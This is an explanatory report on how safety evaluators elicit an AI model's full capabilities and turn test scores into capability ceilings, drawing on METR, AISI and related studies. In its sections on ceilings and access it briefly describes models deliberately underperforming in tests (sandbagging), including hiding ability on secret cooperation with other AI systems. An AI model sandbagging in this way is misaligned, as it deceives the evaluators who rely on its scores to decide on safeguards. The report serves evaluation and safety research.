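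Models with little training for independent work tend to give up or act as if a user were present. On ten unsolved tasks, three of the older models claimed that the task was impossible, asked for more information or gave instructions to a user in 20% to 60% of their messages. They also called a tool in fewer than 75% of their messages, although the scaffold was designed for a call in every message. Each message without a call triggered an automatic prompt to continue, which used up tokens and cluttered the model's context. Evaluators can count missing calls automatically, but they can't tell from the count whether an agent stopped because of its training or because it had run out of ideas.

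A poor prompt may leave out facts that every task requires, such as the current date or the correct way to use a tool. When the same mistake recurs across unrelated tasks, evaluators change the prompt and check whether the mistake disappears. Settings can cause similar problems. AISI had set reasoning to "high" for every reasoning model, but the token counts showed that two of them did hardly any reasoning.

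An agent also scores lower if a tool breaks or if the agent neglects a useful one. METR's example is an agent that reads websites through the command line even though it has a browser. Error messages and counts of tool calls reveal many of these problems. In AISI's study, 80% of one older model's tool calls went to the submission tool, which suggests it was mostly guessing.

A scaffold can lower a score when it summarizes the history of a long run. If the summary omits a database password the agent found earlier, the agent has to find it again. Someone reading the transcript can spot this by comparing what the agent learned early in the run with what the scaffold later showed it. To measure the scaffold's overall effect, the evaluator has to run the same model with a different scaffold.

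Bugs are easy to miss in an average score. In METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), the scoring code rejected some correct answers because they contained spaces or line breaks. METR found the bug by reading runs on tasks where one scaffold did much worse than another. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, warns in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) that the company running the model may also distort results by serving a degraded version, for example one with compressed weights. It recommends running a few tasks first and comparing the results with the developer's published scores.

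### METR's elicitation guidelines

METR's guidelines are meant to help evaluators estimate what a model could do after a moderate amount of further work, without doing all of that work. The evaluator starts by giving the model at least basic training in following instructions, using tools and working independently. The agent must be able to reason in writing, use a command line and handle tasks that involve more text than it can process at once. If several versions of the model or scaffold exist, the evaluator uses the strongest.

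The evaluator then improves the agent on development tasks, which are separate from the test tasks, by repeatedly reading failed runs and fixing the most important causes of failure. The evaluator can stop after dealing with all spurious failures and every major type of other failure. If new types keep appearing, fixing the five most important ones is enough. The agent attempts the test tasks only after this work is finished.

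METR sorts the remaining failures into spurious failures and real failures, both described in the first section, and trade-offs. A trade-off has an easy fix for the task at hand, but the fix may make the agent worse at other tasks.

Suppose the invented agent attempts ten test tasks, each on a different simulated network. On one, it takes over the web server and finds the database password, then asks for permission to connect and waits for a reply, but no user is present. This failure is spurious because an attentive person with no knowledge of cyber security could spot the mistake, the agent makes it repeatedly, and a prompt stating that no user is present would help on almost any task. The evaluator can add that line and rerun the task, tell the agent to go ahead and let the run continue, or count the run as a success.

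On another network, the agent checks every command twice and rereads every file, and it runs out of tokens just as it reaches the database. Telling it to check less would have helped here, but could cause careless errors on a network where one wrong command locks the agent out. The evaluator can either repair such a trade-off failure during the test, as if it were spurious, or look for a good balance on the development tasks and accept any such failures that remain in the test.

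On another network, the agent reaches the database but finds the flag encrypted. It misunderstands how the encryption key was generated and spends the rest of the run trying variations of the same wrong idea. This is a real failure, because no general advice in the prompt would correct it. The evaluator should try to improve this kind of reasoning on the development tasks, through training or better tools, but must not correct it during the test.

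### How the categories affect the score

How failures are categorized can decide whether a model crosses a threshold. Suppose the agent succeeds on three of the ten test tasks, and of its seven failures, two are spurious, two are trade-offs and three are real.

| How the evaluator treats the failures | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Leaves them all as failures | 30% |
| Fixes and reruns the two spurious ones, of which one succeeds | 40% |
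| Counts the two spurious ones as successes | 50% |
| Also counts the two trade-offs as successes | 70% |

The hypothetical developer promised stronger protection at a 50% success rate. METR's guidelines allow every treatment in the table except the first, so two evaluators could both follow the guidelines and still disagree about whether the same ten runs reached that threshold.

To limit this freedom, METR asks for a written explanation of every run that still counts as a failure. An outside reviewer can then check that each one is a real failure or a trade-off, and that the evaluators tried to fix the problem if it was among the most important ones on the development tasks. METR also treats it as evidence of gaming if the score drops significantly when evaluators exclude or repeat runs. Another warning sign is a wide spread of scores on one task, such as 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of 10,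 which may mean that the agent sometimes crashes or that a lucky guess can score highly.

At the end, the evaluators declare that they know of no easy way to improve the agent's performance dramatically. Ideally, another team would later test this claim by trying to improve the agent. A safety margin has to cover any improvements the evaluators missed.

When METR published the guidelines, it had not confirmed its categories by experiment or carried out a full evaluation using the guidelines. The boundaries between the categories probably also shift over time, since a failure with no known fix may later have a routine one.

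### Keeping the test separate from the tuning

AISI's structured protocol is a checklist for experiments that compare ways of eliciting a capability. Researchers choose a baseline and a type of analysis, and run a small pilot study. They fix glaring failures and try techniques such as different prompts, external tools, choosing the best of several answers, or having several copies of the model criticise each other. They report the techniques that failed as well as those that worked, so that colleagues don't repeat the experiments.

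The protocol also warns against data leakage, in which information from the test influences the agent's design. Suppose an evaluator tries 20 prompts on the same 30 tasks, and the agent has a 30% chance of success on every run whichever prompt it receives. The best prompt will score about 46% on average, purely by luck. Reporting that figure would overestimate the agent, which would probably score about 30% on new tasks with the same prompt.

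To avoid this, the International Network recommends dividing the tasks into three sets, and refers to AISI's protocol for the details. Evaluators use an exploratory set of about two to five tasks to see how the model behaves. They compare prompts and settings on a tuning set, typically 70% to 80% of the tasks. The remaining 20% to 30% form the evaluation set, which they do not look at until they finish tuning. The network calls failure to separate the data one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

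This protection makes the final score less precise. If AISI divided its 71 capture-the-flag tasks this way, the evaluation set would contain 14 to 21 tasks. With one run per task and a success rate of 50%, the 95% margin of error would exceed 20 percentage points. The network acknowledges that its percentages are only a starting point and that the number of tasks in each set matters more.

METR's repairs during the test need not break the rule against looking at the evaluation set, because METR allows them only for spurious failures, whose fixes should work on almost any task, and for other types of failure that the evaluators had decided in advance to repair. METR also asks evaluators to check whether the agent scores much better on the development tasks than on the test, because an agent too closely fitted to the development tasks may do worse on new ones.

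AISI also uses elicitation experiments to represent different attackers. A novice may only be able to write simple prompts and may not recognise a wrong answer, while a well-funded group can build a complex scaffold. The result from a basic prompt may therefore be more relevant to a novice than the best score from an elicitation experiment.

### Gains measured in training compute

A 10-point gain on a mathematics test is hard to compare with a 10-point gain on a programming test. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) therefore converts improvements into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. This is how much more training computation a model would have needed to do equally well without the improvement.

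If C is the computation used to train the model and C′ is the computation that an unimproved model would need to match the improved one, then

compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

Toolformer is a small language model fine-tuned (trained further) to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It outperformed GPT-3 on several benchmarks for facts and mathematics. Training GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10²³ calculations, roughly 20 times the approximately 1.5 × 10²² used to train Toolformer's underlying model. Because Toolformer did better than GPT-3, the gain on these benchmarks was equivalent to increasing training calculations at least 20-fold.

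| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training, as a share of the original | Cost per use, compared with the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | More than 20 on some benchmarks | 0.1% | 1 times |
| Asking the model to reason step by step | More than 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 times |
| An agent that searches for solutions and learns from mistakes | More than 10 on a coding benchmark | None | About 80 times |
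| Choosing the best of 100 answers with a trained checker | More than 26 on a mathematics benchmark | 0.05% | 200 times |
| Training on human instructions and preferences | More than 3,900 at following instructions, none on many language benchmarks | 0.3% | 1 times |

Most of the techniques Davidson and colleagues studied improved benchmark performance by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and the extra training usually cost less than 1% as much as the original training. This matters for dangerous capability evaluations because far more people can afford such improvements than can afford to train a leading model.

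The individual numbers are less reliable than the general pattern. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and calculated the gains from other researchers' published results. A gain of 20 on one benchmark doesn't make a model equivalent to one with 20 times the training, because most techniques help with particular kinds of task, while more training helps with nearly all of them. Instruction training and step-by-step reasoning have since become standard in commercial models, so evaluators can't expect the same gains from them again.

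### METR's experiment of 2024

METR tested how much it could improve a model that the developer had already trained to follow instructions. It assembled 195 moderately easy agent tasks, including programming exercises, repairs to faulty servers and questions that required web searches. Each agent had 500,000 tokens per task, and performance had levelled off by then, so more tokens would probably have added little.

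METR first tested the base version of GPT-4, which had learned only to predict text, in a simple scaffold with an example of how an agent behaves. It then used the same scaffold to test versions that OpenAI had trained further. Finally, it kept the best of these models and added its own improvements, including tools for browsing, editing files and structured reasoning. The most advanced agent generated eight possible actions at every step and chose the one rated highest by another model, which METR had trained on 8,947 human ratings.

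| Agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Base GPT-4 in the simple scaffold | 5% ± 2 |
| GPT-4 after OpenAI's further training, same scaffold | 30% ± 6 |
| The same GPT-4 with all of METR's improvements | 38% ± 6 |

OpenAI's training raised the success rate by about as much as replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 did in METR's best scaffold. METR's own work added only 8 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. METR concluded that evaluators should make sure a model has been trained in instruction-following and basic agency before they test it. It also suggested, more tentatively, that once a developer has done this training well, it is hard to make large further gains.

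The experiment may overstate or understate both gaps. METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the base model, so its true performance may have been higher. METR also favoured tasks on which its current agents would sometimes succeed, which tends to exaggerate the differences between those agents. On the other hand, METR could train GPT-4 only through OpenAI's limited public service and never trained it on human demonstrations of the tasks. The tasks were also not specifically about dangerous capabilities, and METR thought there might be more room for easy gains in skills OpenAI had not worked on.

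More elaborate scaffolds didn't always help. Two open-source agents, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct, did noticeably worse with GPT-4 than METR's simple scaffold did. An evaluator who had tried only one of these two agents would have underestimated the model.

### Three scaffolds and five models

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared scaffolds on much newer models. GAIA is a set of assistant tasks that require web searches, file reading and several steps of reasoning. Starace preregistered predictions and an analysis plan, then ran five models with three scaffolds on 53 easier questions (Level 1) and 86 harder ones (Level 2), with three attempts at each.

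ReAct, the simplest scaffold, lets the model alternate between reasoning and using tools. Planner-then-executor requires the model to write a complete plan before using any tools. Planner-Actor-Rater assigns planning, execution and progress review to three separate roles.

The table shows the difference in accuracy between the best and worst scaffold for each model:

| Model | Gap on Level 1 (points) | Gap on Level 2 (points) |
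|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 |

Opus answered 56% of the Level 2 questions correctly with ReAct and 84% with Planner-Actor-Rater. Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on their scaffolds. The prediction held for the Claude models on Level 1, but on Level 2 the most capable of them had the largest gap between scaffolds.

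No scaffold was best for every model. Gemini with the planner-then-executor scaffold had the highest Level 2 accuracy of any combination, at 86%, but Haiku with the same scaffold answered only 23% of the easier Level 1 questions correctly. Using one scaffold for all models may therefore be a poor way to measure each model's maximum capability.

Part of the Level 2 result depends on how Starace handled a software fault. Anthropic's service sometimes returned an error code that its own software couldn't read. The fault mostly affected Opus and Sonnet in the two planning scaffolds, and the table leaves out the affected runs. If they are counted as failures, the Opus gap falls from 28 points to 14 on Level 2 and rises from 3 to 13 on Level 1. Leaving out the affected runs could bias the result if the fault occurred more often on hard questions.

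The scaffolds also had different tools. ReAct had a web browser, while the others had a search tool and a text editor, so comparisons with ReAct reflect differences in both structure and tools. This is a serious limitation on Level 2, where most of the Opus gap is between ReAct and the two planning scaffolds. Starace also ran every model with its reasoning mode off, so the planning scaffolds may have supplied some of the planning that the models would otherwise have done themselves.

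### Claude Code and Codex

*You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a post criticizing METR's time horizons, argued that METR underestimates models because its scaffolds are almost certainly worse than Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. METR replied that it had tested both.

In the latest of these tests, METR ran Claude Opus 4.5 with Claude Code and with its own version of ReAct. It ran GPT-5 with Codex and with Triframe, a METR scaffold that generates several possible actions, compares them and carries out the best. METR then simulated repeating the study with different samples of tasks. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the repeats, so neither had an advantage. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, which suggests Triframe may be better, but the difference is not statistically significant.

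The transcripts suggest why the commercial agents didn't do better. Their developers designed them mainly for people who check in on the work, but METR's tasks give the agent no human help. GPT-5 in Codex often ended its runs by offering to do more, though there was no user to reply. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code noted at the last step of a plan that its solution was poor, but submitted it anyway. In several others, it ran a script that used most of its limited queries but didn't print the results.

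METR thinks small changes, such as a prompt that discourages giving up early, might improve these agents moderately. OpenAI's GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 specialised for coding, might also do better in Codex than GPT-5 did, though METR doubts it would more than double the time horizon. Underestimating the horizon by a factor of two would be a large error for an evaluator working close to a capability threshold. The results are good evidence against a very large elicitation gap on these software tasks, but they don't rule out a moderate one.

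These findings don't necessarily conflict with Starace's. METR compared capable scaffolds on software tasks, while Starace's scaffolds had different tools and ran models with reasoning turned off. METR also saw signs that the best scaffold depends on the model. In preliminary measurements, Opus 4.5 did better with ReAct, and GPT-5 did better with Triframe.

### Whether training for agency closes the gap

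Some sources of the gap seem to shrink as developers train models to work as agents. In AISI's transcript study, older models often asked for help or declared a task impossible, but the newest model from each developer hardly ever did so on the sample of tasks that AISI checked for these behaviours. This fits METR's 2024 experiment, in which the developer's training accounted for most of the gain.

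Training models to be better agents does not remove the safeguards that developers add. One of the two newest models AISI tested triggered a usage policy warning in 31% of its runs across the full set of tasks, and a refusal phrase appeared in 10%. Stronger safeguards could make refusals a larger cause of underestimated capabilities, even as agents become more competent.

Large gaps also remain on difficult tasks. Starace cites research by Pimpale and colleagues (2025) in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% on a software benchmark with low elicitation effort and 62.2% with high effort. Starace's own results for Opus 4.7 suggest that newer models still have such gaps, although the size of this one is uncertain because the tools differed and reasoning was disabled. Newer models also tend to gain more from larger token budgets in cyber tests (see the previous section).

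One possible explanation is that a weak model fails hard tasks with any scaffold, while a stronger model is close enough to success that a better scaffold lets it succeed. The gap would then be largest on tasks near the limit of a model's ability, and would shift to harder tasks with each generation of models. The available studies are too small and too different from one another to establish this. But they do show that evaluators can't infer a small gap for a new model from a small gap for an older model on easier tasks.

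Scaffolds may matter less when ranking models. According to Starace, a study by Ndzomga (2026) with 33 scaffolds found that the order of models stayed stable even when their absolute scores became hard to predict. A stable ranking is of little help in deciding whether a model has reached a capability threshold, because that depends on its absolute score.

### The access evaluators need

Evaluators can remove an obstacle only if they have enough access to the model. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes three levels of access. Black-box access, which outside evaluators often receive, lets them send prompts and read the output. Grey-box access adds limited information about the model's internal calculations and the ability to train it on the evaluator's own data. White-box access lets evaluators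 examine and change all of the internal calculations and control the training method.

| Possible cause of a low score | Access that helps evaluators check it |
|---|---|
| Refusals or safety filters | A version without training to refuse, and the ability to turn off filters |
| A misunderstanding or an early decision to give up | The model's full written reasoning |
| Too little training for the task | Further training on the evaluator's own data |
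| An unsuitable scaffold or settings | Details of the developer's own scaffold and settings |
| A success rate too low to measure in a few runs | The probability of each token the model could have produced |

Capable models may also underperform deliberately in evaluations, as METR's *Progress Report* (2026) notes, so prompting alone cannot settle what a model can do.

The access an evaluator needs depends on the claim being tested. To learn what ordinary users could do with a model, the evaluator needs at least a version that does not refuse requests, since some users will find ways around the safeguards. If attackers might steal the weights, or the developer plans to publish them, the evaluator also needs to train the model further, because anyone with the weights could do the same.

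Charnock and colleagues propose three standard levels that combine access to the model with information about it. They suggest black-box access and minimal information for minor updates or low-risk models. For a significant jump in capability, they suggest grey-box access and substantial information, such as the developer's testing methods. They reserve white-box access and comprehensive information for cases such as a much larger jump or a release decision that depends on the evaluation. They based these levels on published research and discussions with experts. No experiment has yet shown how much each level would improve a test's accuracy.

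Giving evaluators deeper access to a model creates security risks. Token probabilities can reveal details of the model's design, and an evaluator's training data could help criminals if it leaked. Charnock and colleagues recommend that developers keep the weights on their own servers and let evaluators work through a controlled connection or on site.

Evaluators also need time to use the access. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but outside evaluators had only about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't build their own scaffolds or rerun failed tests. A tester with full access to a model but only a week may be unable to complete the cycle that METR's guidelines require: reading failures, fixing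 them and testing again.

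## From a measured score to a ceiling on capability

Testing a model gives evaluators a score. A developer who wants to do without extra safeguards needs a stronger claim, a ceiling on what the model could do when other people use it or a few months later. To establish that ceiling, evaluators have to adjust the score and defend a set of assumptions.

### What a ceiling claim has to specify

An evaluator of a hypothetical model could state with 95% confidence that, over the next six months, a criminal group with ordinary paid access and $10,000 for computing will not get the model to succeed in 80% of its attempts at cyber attacks that take an expert 60 hours. This claim can be checked, unlike the claim that the model "cannot carry out serious cyber attacks".

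| What the claim specifies | In the example | A version that is harder to support |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | A criminal group | A state agency with its own AI researchers |
| Access | Ordinary paid access | Stolen weights, which the actor can train further |
| Budget | $10,000 | $1 million |
| Period | Six months | As long as copies of the weights exist |
| Confidence | 95% | 99.9% |

The success rate matters too. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time on 60-hour tasks would probably succeed half the time on tasks several times as long. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, for example, the 50% horizon (the task length at which the model succeeds half the time) was about five times the 80% horizon. An attacker who can retry would care more about the 50% horizon.

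### Bounding the users and bounding the model

Clymer, writing for Redwood Research, distinguishes two kinds of elicitation. Human-bounding elicitation estimates the most that people could get out of a model by prompting it, giving it a scaffold or training it further. Generalisation-bounding elicitation estimates how dangerously the model itself might act if something in deployment triggers behaviour that the test did not.

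To bound what people could get a model to do, an evaluator compares their labour and skill with those of a red team, a group that plays the attacker on the developer's behalf. Clymer's example is a red team of 100 full-time contractors, which probably has more members and more skill than all the lone terrorists who might use the model. The team can't match every programmer who experiments with an openly published model, but it can read whatever they publish, just as the terrorists can. The bound holds only for current conditions, so the developer has to repeat the test as methods improve. Repeating the test works only while the weights stay on secure servers, because a developer can't withdraw a stolen or published model when a new technique makes it dangerous.

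Comparing people doesn't show whether a model is deliberately underperforming in tests, which researchers call sandbagging. Training a model to help with every request should remove a general reluctance to do harmful tasks, but it may not remove sandbagging on a few important ones. Suppose a developer has ten dangerous tasks, trains the model to do its best on five and tests it on the other five. A model that sandbags only on secret cooperation with other AI systems will still look harmless if that is one of the five test tasks.

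Clymer therefore suggests looking for indirect signs, such as scores below the trend of earlier models, or failures on easy tasks by a model that passes hard ones. These signs are less useful for unusual abilities, because nobody knows what score to expect.

### METR's example protocol

In March 2024, METR published an example that goes through every step from a score to a decision. It covers agents that could do serious harm with little human help, including agents running on stolen weights.

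The protocol sorts tasks into seven levels by how long they take a person. The lowest level covers 1 to 4 minutes, and each level's range is four times as long as the one below, up to 64 to 256 hours. The evaluator averages the runs of each task, then the tasks of each level, and adds the seven averages to get a number L. The score in hours is

H = 4^L / 60

Every level counts equally, however many tasks it contains, so METR can add tasks without having to move its thresholds. Two of METR's hypothetical agents show what the score captures:

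| Task length | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 minutes | 100% | 100% |
| 4–15 minutes | 97% | 70% |
| 15–60 minutes | 95% | 60% |
| 1–4 hours | 85% | 50% |
| 4–16 hours | 70% | 40% |
| 16–64 hours | 0% | 30% |
| 64–256 hours | 0% | 20% |
| Score | 8.2 hours | 2.8 hours |

Agent B has the lower score, but it completes a fifth of the longest tasks. METR's example of a task at that level is to find a weakness in a network, write a worm that exploits it and turn the network into a botnet. An attacker who can retry would choose agent B, so a ceiling on H does not rule out occasional success on such tasks.

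After calculating the score, the evaluator checks its confidence interval. If a safety case requires 95% confidence that the model is below a threshold, and the interval still includes the threshold after one run per task, the evaluator runs all the tasks again. The evaluator repeats this until the whole interval is below the threshold, or the developer treats the model as above it. METR asks for a correction for early stopping, because an evaluator who can stop whenever the result is favourable will sometimes stop when the score is low by chance.

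The evaluator then adjusts the score for what could happen after the test. A developer about to train a model with four times the effective compute (training computation, adjusted for better methods) needs to know whether it could safely hold the larger model's weights. A developer about to publish the weights needs to allow for other people training the model further. METR pointed to its rough estimates of elicitation gaps but gave no standard adjustment. Finally, the evaluator compares the adjusted score with the thresholds for each decision.

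METR could not yet defend a full set of thresholds, so it offered only one, which it called very conservative. If a model's measured score was below 1 hour, METR considered it unlikely that keeping, using, releasing or scaling up the model (by up to four times) would pose more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophic harm. METR's later time horizons use a similar but not identical measure. By that measure, OpenAI's o1 was below the limit in December 2024, but Claude Opus 4.6 was at about 12 times the limit in February 2026. Developers can no longer use the 1-hour limit to clear any leading model. A model above the limit isn't necessarily dangerous, but its developer needs a more detailed argument that it is safe.

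### A worked example with a 60-hour threshold

Suppose a developer has promised stronger protection if the invented model's 80% time horizon on cyber tasks could reach 60 hours within six months. In a test with 2.5 million tokens per run, the horizon is 2 hours, with a 95% upper confidence limit of 4 hours.

A realistic attacker could afford 50 million tokens. AISI estimated that, for the strongest models, raising the token budget to this level lengthened the 80% horizon on cyber tasks from 2 hours to 14, a factor of 7. The evaluator also has to allow for progress. Newsroom America reports a doubling time of four months on METR's original chart, so six months brings one and a half doublings, or a factor of 2^1.5, about 2.8.

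2 hours × 7 × 2.8 = about 40 hours

This result is below the 60-hour threshold. But if the evaluator starts from the upper confidence limit, the result is about 79 hours, and the developer has to add the protection. To keep the result below the threshold, the starting value must be below about 3 hours. The safety margin between the measured horizon and the threshold is therefore a factor of 20.

The evaluator could narrow the interval by adding tasks. When METR enlarged its suite, it raised the number of tasks of at least 8 hours from 14 to 31, which made the intervals for recent models significantly narrower. The calculation also leaves out better scaffolds. If a better scaffold lengthened the horizon by half, the central estimate would rise from 40 hours to 59.

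The ceiling also depends on the assumed rate of progress. *METR Time Horizons* reports growth of about 10 times a year in METR's updated data, compared with about 3 times a year before 2024, and forecasts a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027.

| Assumed progress | Factor over six months | Starting from 2 hours | Starting from 4 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times a year | 1.7 | 24 hours | 48 hours |
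| Doubling every 4 months | 2.8 | 40 hours | 79 hours |
| 10 times a year | 3.2 | 44 hours | 89 hours |
| Doubling every 3 months | 4 | 56 hours | 112 hours |

### Whether cautious factors overstate the risk

Multiplying cautious values for every factor can produce a limit with far more than the intended confidence. If an evaluator is 95% sure that each of the three numbers in the calculation (2 hours, 7 and 2.8) is less than double its estimate, doubling all three would multiply the 40-hour result by eight and give about 317 hours. But if the errors are independent and roughly bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, the chance of exceeding 317 hours is only about 0.2%, and the 95% limit is about 130 hours, or 2^√3 (about 3.3) times the central estimate.

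Under the same assumptions, 79 hours is too low for a 95% limit because it leaves out the uncertainty in the budget and progress factors. The central estimate is 40 hours, but the model would still have about a 28% chance of exceeding the 60-hour threshold.

The errors may also be related. AISI found that newer models gain more from large budgets, so the factor of 7 may grow over the six months. If the 14-hour horizon doubled every 4.7 months, as AISI earlier measured with the small budget, it would reach 34 hours by the end of that period. If it doubled about every 3 months, as AISI's trend with the larger budget implies, it would reach 56 hours. Multiplying the large-budget gain by the small-budget rate of progress would therefore understate the risk.

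Counting the same improvement twice makes the ceiling too high. Past growth in time horizons reflects better training for agents and, in part, better scaffolds. If an evaluator adds a separate factor for next year's scaffolds, the doubling time may already include some of that improvement.

### Factors from another domain

The factor of 7 comes from cyber tasks, and it might be much smaller elsewhere. When METR gave Claude Opus 4.5 four times as many tokens on software tasks, its time horizon barely changed, although the starting budget was already larger than AISI's. If the larger budget lengthened the invented model's horizon by only 20%, the six-month estimate would be about 7 hours instead of 40. On HealthBench, a budget more than 600 times larger had almost no effect. An evaluator who wants a ceiling on medical or biological capability should therefore measure the budget's effect on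 tasks in that domain.

The calculation goes beyond the data even within cyber security. When AISI described its cyber suite, the longest task took 12 hours, so the suite could not test whether a model can complete a 40-hour task.

Test scores may also be a poor guide to real attacks. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) argues that benchmarks can overestimate and underestimate progress at the same time, because scores reflect artefacts of the test environment as well as the ability being tested. A further adjustment for real-world conditions could therefore raise or lower the estimate.

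### A ceiling that METR published

In November 2025, METR published a ceiling on the capability of OpenAI models over the following six months, based on its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The model's measured 50% time horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes.

METR resampled its data many times instead of multiplying separate worst cases, each time estimating both the model's horizon and the growth rate of OpenAI's horizons. It then projected that growth forward, starting 60 days before the release in case OpenAI had already been using an equally capable model internally. The 97.5th percentile for April 2026 was 13 hours 25 minutes. After considering other ways to extrapolate, METR set the ceiling at 20 hours, provided that no breakthrough or unusually large increase in computation broke the trend.

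METR then had to connect the 20 hours to a concrete concern, such as the risk that AI could make AI researchers more than ten times as fast. METR argued that this would require almost complete automation, since checking and correcting AI-written code often takes more than a tenth of the time needed to write it. Agents that succeed half the time on 20-hour tasks would still be too unreliable for that, and METR had found that agents usually do worse in messy real settings than on its tests.

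The ceiling also depended on OpenAI's assurances, which METR had not independently verified. OpenAI said that it had not suppressed relevant capabilities, knew of no evidence directly contradicting METR's results, and had shared any techniques known to drastically improve performance.

METR tested how its choices about tasks and scoring affected the estimate. Without seven faulty tasks, the horizon rose to 3 hours 28 minutes. When METR also counted cheating runs as successes, it rose to about 5 hours 15 minutes, with an upper limit of 17.4 hours. METR considered this far from concerning. Both changes bias the estimate upwards, but six months of growth from that upper limit would exceed the 20-hour ceiling, so the result was less secure with these changes than under METR's standard method.

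Later measurements partly support the forecast. According to Lee, Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon was twice the estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. GPT-5.2's horizon was therefore about 6 hours, well below the ceiling. The forecast covered only OpenAI, so results from Anthropic's models can't confirm or refute it.

### The assumptions behind a ceiling

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, list three assumptions that evaluators need in order to rule out a dangerous capability in an existing model. They judge the assumptions easier to defend for misuse by people than for harm by an AI acting on its own:

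| Assumption | Misuse by people | Harm by an autonomous AI |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators have considered all relevant routes to harm | May be justifiable with expert help | Much harder, since an AI may find routes that people miss |
| A model that fails the test tasks can't do the dangerous task | Potentially justifiable | Unclear, since an AI may succeed in inhuman ways |
| Evaluators have elicited enough of the model's ability | May be justifiable if evaluators have better access than users | Unclear, since it requires the model's true limit |

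The second assumption is hard to satisfy. In the 60-hour example, the test tasks involve breaking into a simulated network. A criminal who uses the model to write convincing emails and collect passwords may never need that skill. The ceiling could therefore be correct for network intrusion without covering the easiest way to gain access.

Forecasts about future models depend on seven assumptions. The first two are that evaluators foresee the routes to harm and choose valid tests for precursors, the abilities they expect to appear before the dangerous ones. The next three are that the precursors are necessary for the dangerous abilities, that evaluators elicit the precursors adequately, and that the gap in training computation between the two is large enough for evaluators to notice the precursors first. The last two are that evaluators track everything that improves models and turn that information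 into accurate forecasts.

Barnett and Thiergart think developers could probably track these inputs if they had to report them honestly. They see no rigorous way to show that precursors come first or that the gap is long enough. They want regulators to require developers to publish and defend such assumptions, and to halt development if the justification is inadequate.

Barnett and Thiergart's standard is stricter than METR's, because METR's ceiling leaves some probability that a trend will break. Their list of assumptions is a useful checklist for either standard, and some of the assumptions now have evidence that they lacked in 2024. For example, METR's forecast for OpenAI is a small start on the track record that Barnett and Thiergart said did not exist.

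A case at Anthropic shows how fragile such forecasts are. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors) that Anthropic set a threshold at AI speeding up research enough to make two years of progress in one. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said it did not believe its models had reached this threshold. After 11 weeks of access to internal data, METR estimated that progress was about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI.

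The estimate doesn't prove that Anthropic's claim was wrong, because its range includes values on both sides of the threshold and the total speed-up isn't the same as the part due to AI. Still, thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that METR's Ajeya Cotra thought the company appeared to have crossed its threshold already.

METR's access affected what it could learn. For its September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) had 10 business days of access for capability tests and used five tasks. It also looked for signs that AI was dramatically accelerating Anthropic's research, but did not set out to verify compliance with a company threshold. The later investigation covered three unreleased models that were more capable than any public one, so an outsider tracking only public models would have missed part of the trend.

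Such a change could also invalidate the six-month factor in the cyber example. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's finding that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. If time horizons had been doubling every four months and sped up by the same factor, the estimate would rise from 40 hours to about 100. A ceiling can therefore depend heavily on the assumption that progress stays steady, although nobody has shown that time horizons speed up when benchmark scores do.

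### A mathematical model of detection

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, describe how tests can miss a dangerous ability. They place all dangers on one scale. The AI system's true level is yₜ, and evaluators report ŷ, the highest level that any test demonstrates. The function r(y) gives the sensitivity of the tests at each level. The probability that the reported level is at most ŷ is

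F(ŷ) = exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from ŷ to yₜ

If the tests have the same sensitivity k everywhere, the chance of noticing that a system has passed a threshold y* is

1 − exp(−k(yₜ − y*))

Suppose one unit on the scale is a doubling of the time horizon and k is 1. Evaluators then have a 63% chance of noticing a system one doubling past the threshold, and a 95% chance at three doublings. If horizons double every four months, evaluators reach that 95% chance a year after systems cross the threshold. If k is 3, they reach it after four months.

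Bova and colleagues use ŷ as a lower bound on danger. The formula can also give a ceiling if the evaluator knows the sensitivity, k. Setting F to 5% puts the 95% upper limit 3/k units above the highest level demonstrated. With k = 1, the ceiling is three doublings above the demonstrated horizon, or eight times as long. With k = 3, it is twice as long.

Evaluators rarely know k. Better elicitation raises it, and an old scaffold that doesn't suit a new kind of model lowers it. If the suite has no tasks longer than 12 hours, its sensitivity above 12 hours is zero, so an agent that solves the longest tasks would get the same result whether its true horizon was 20 hours or 200. Partly for this reason, Bova and colleagues recommend spending on harder tests as well as tests near the current frontier.

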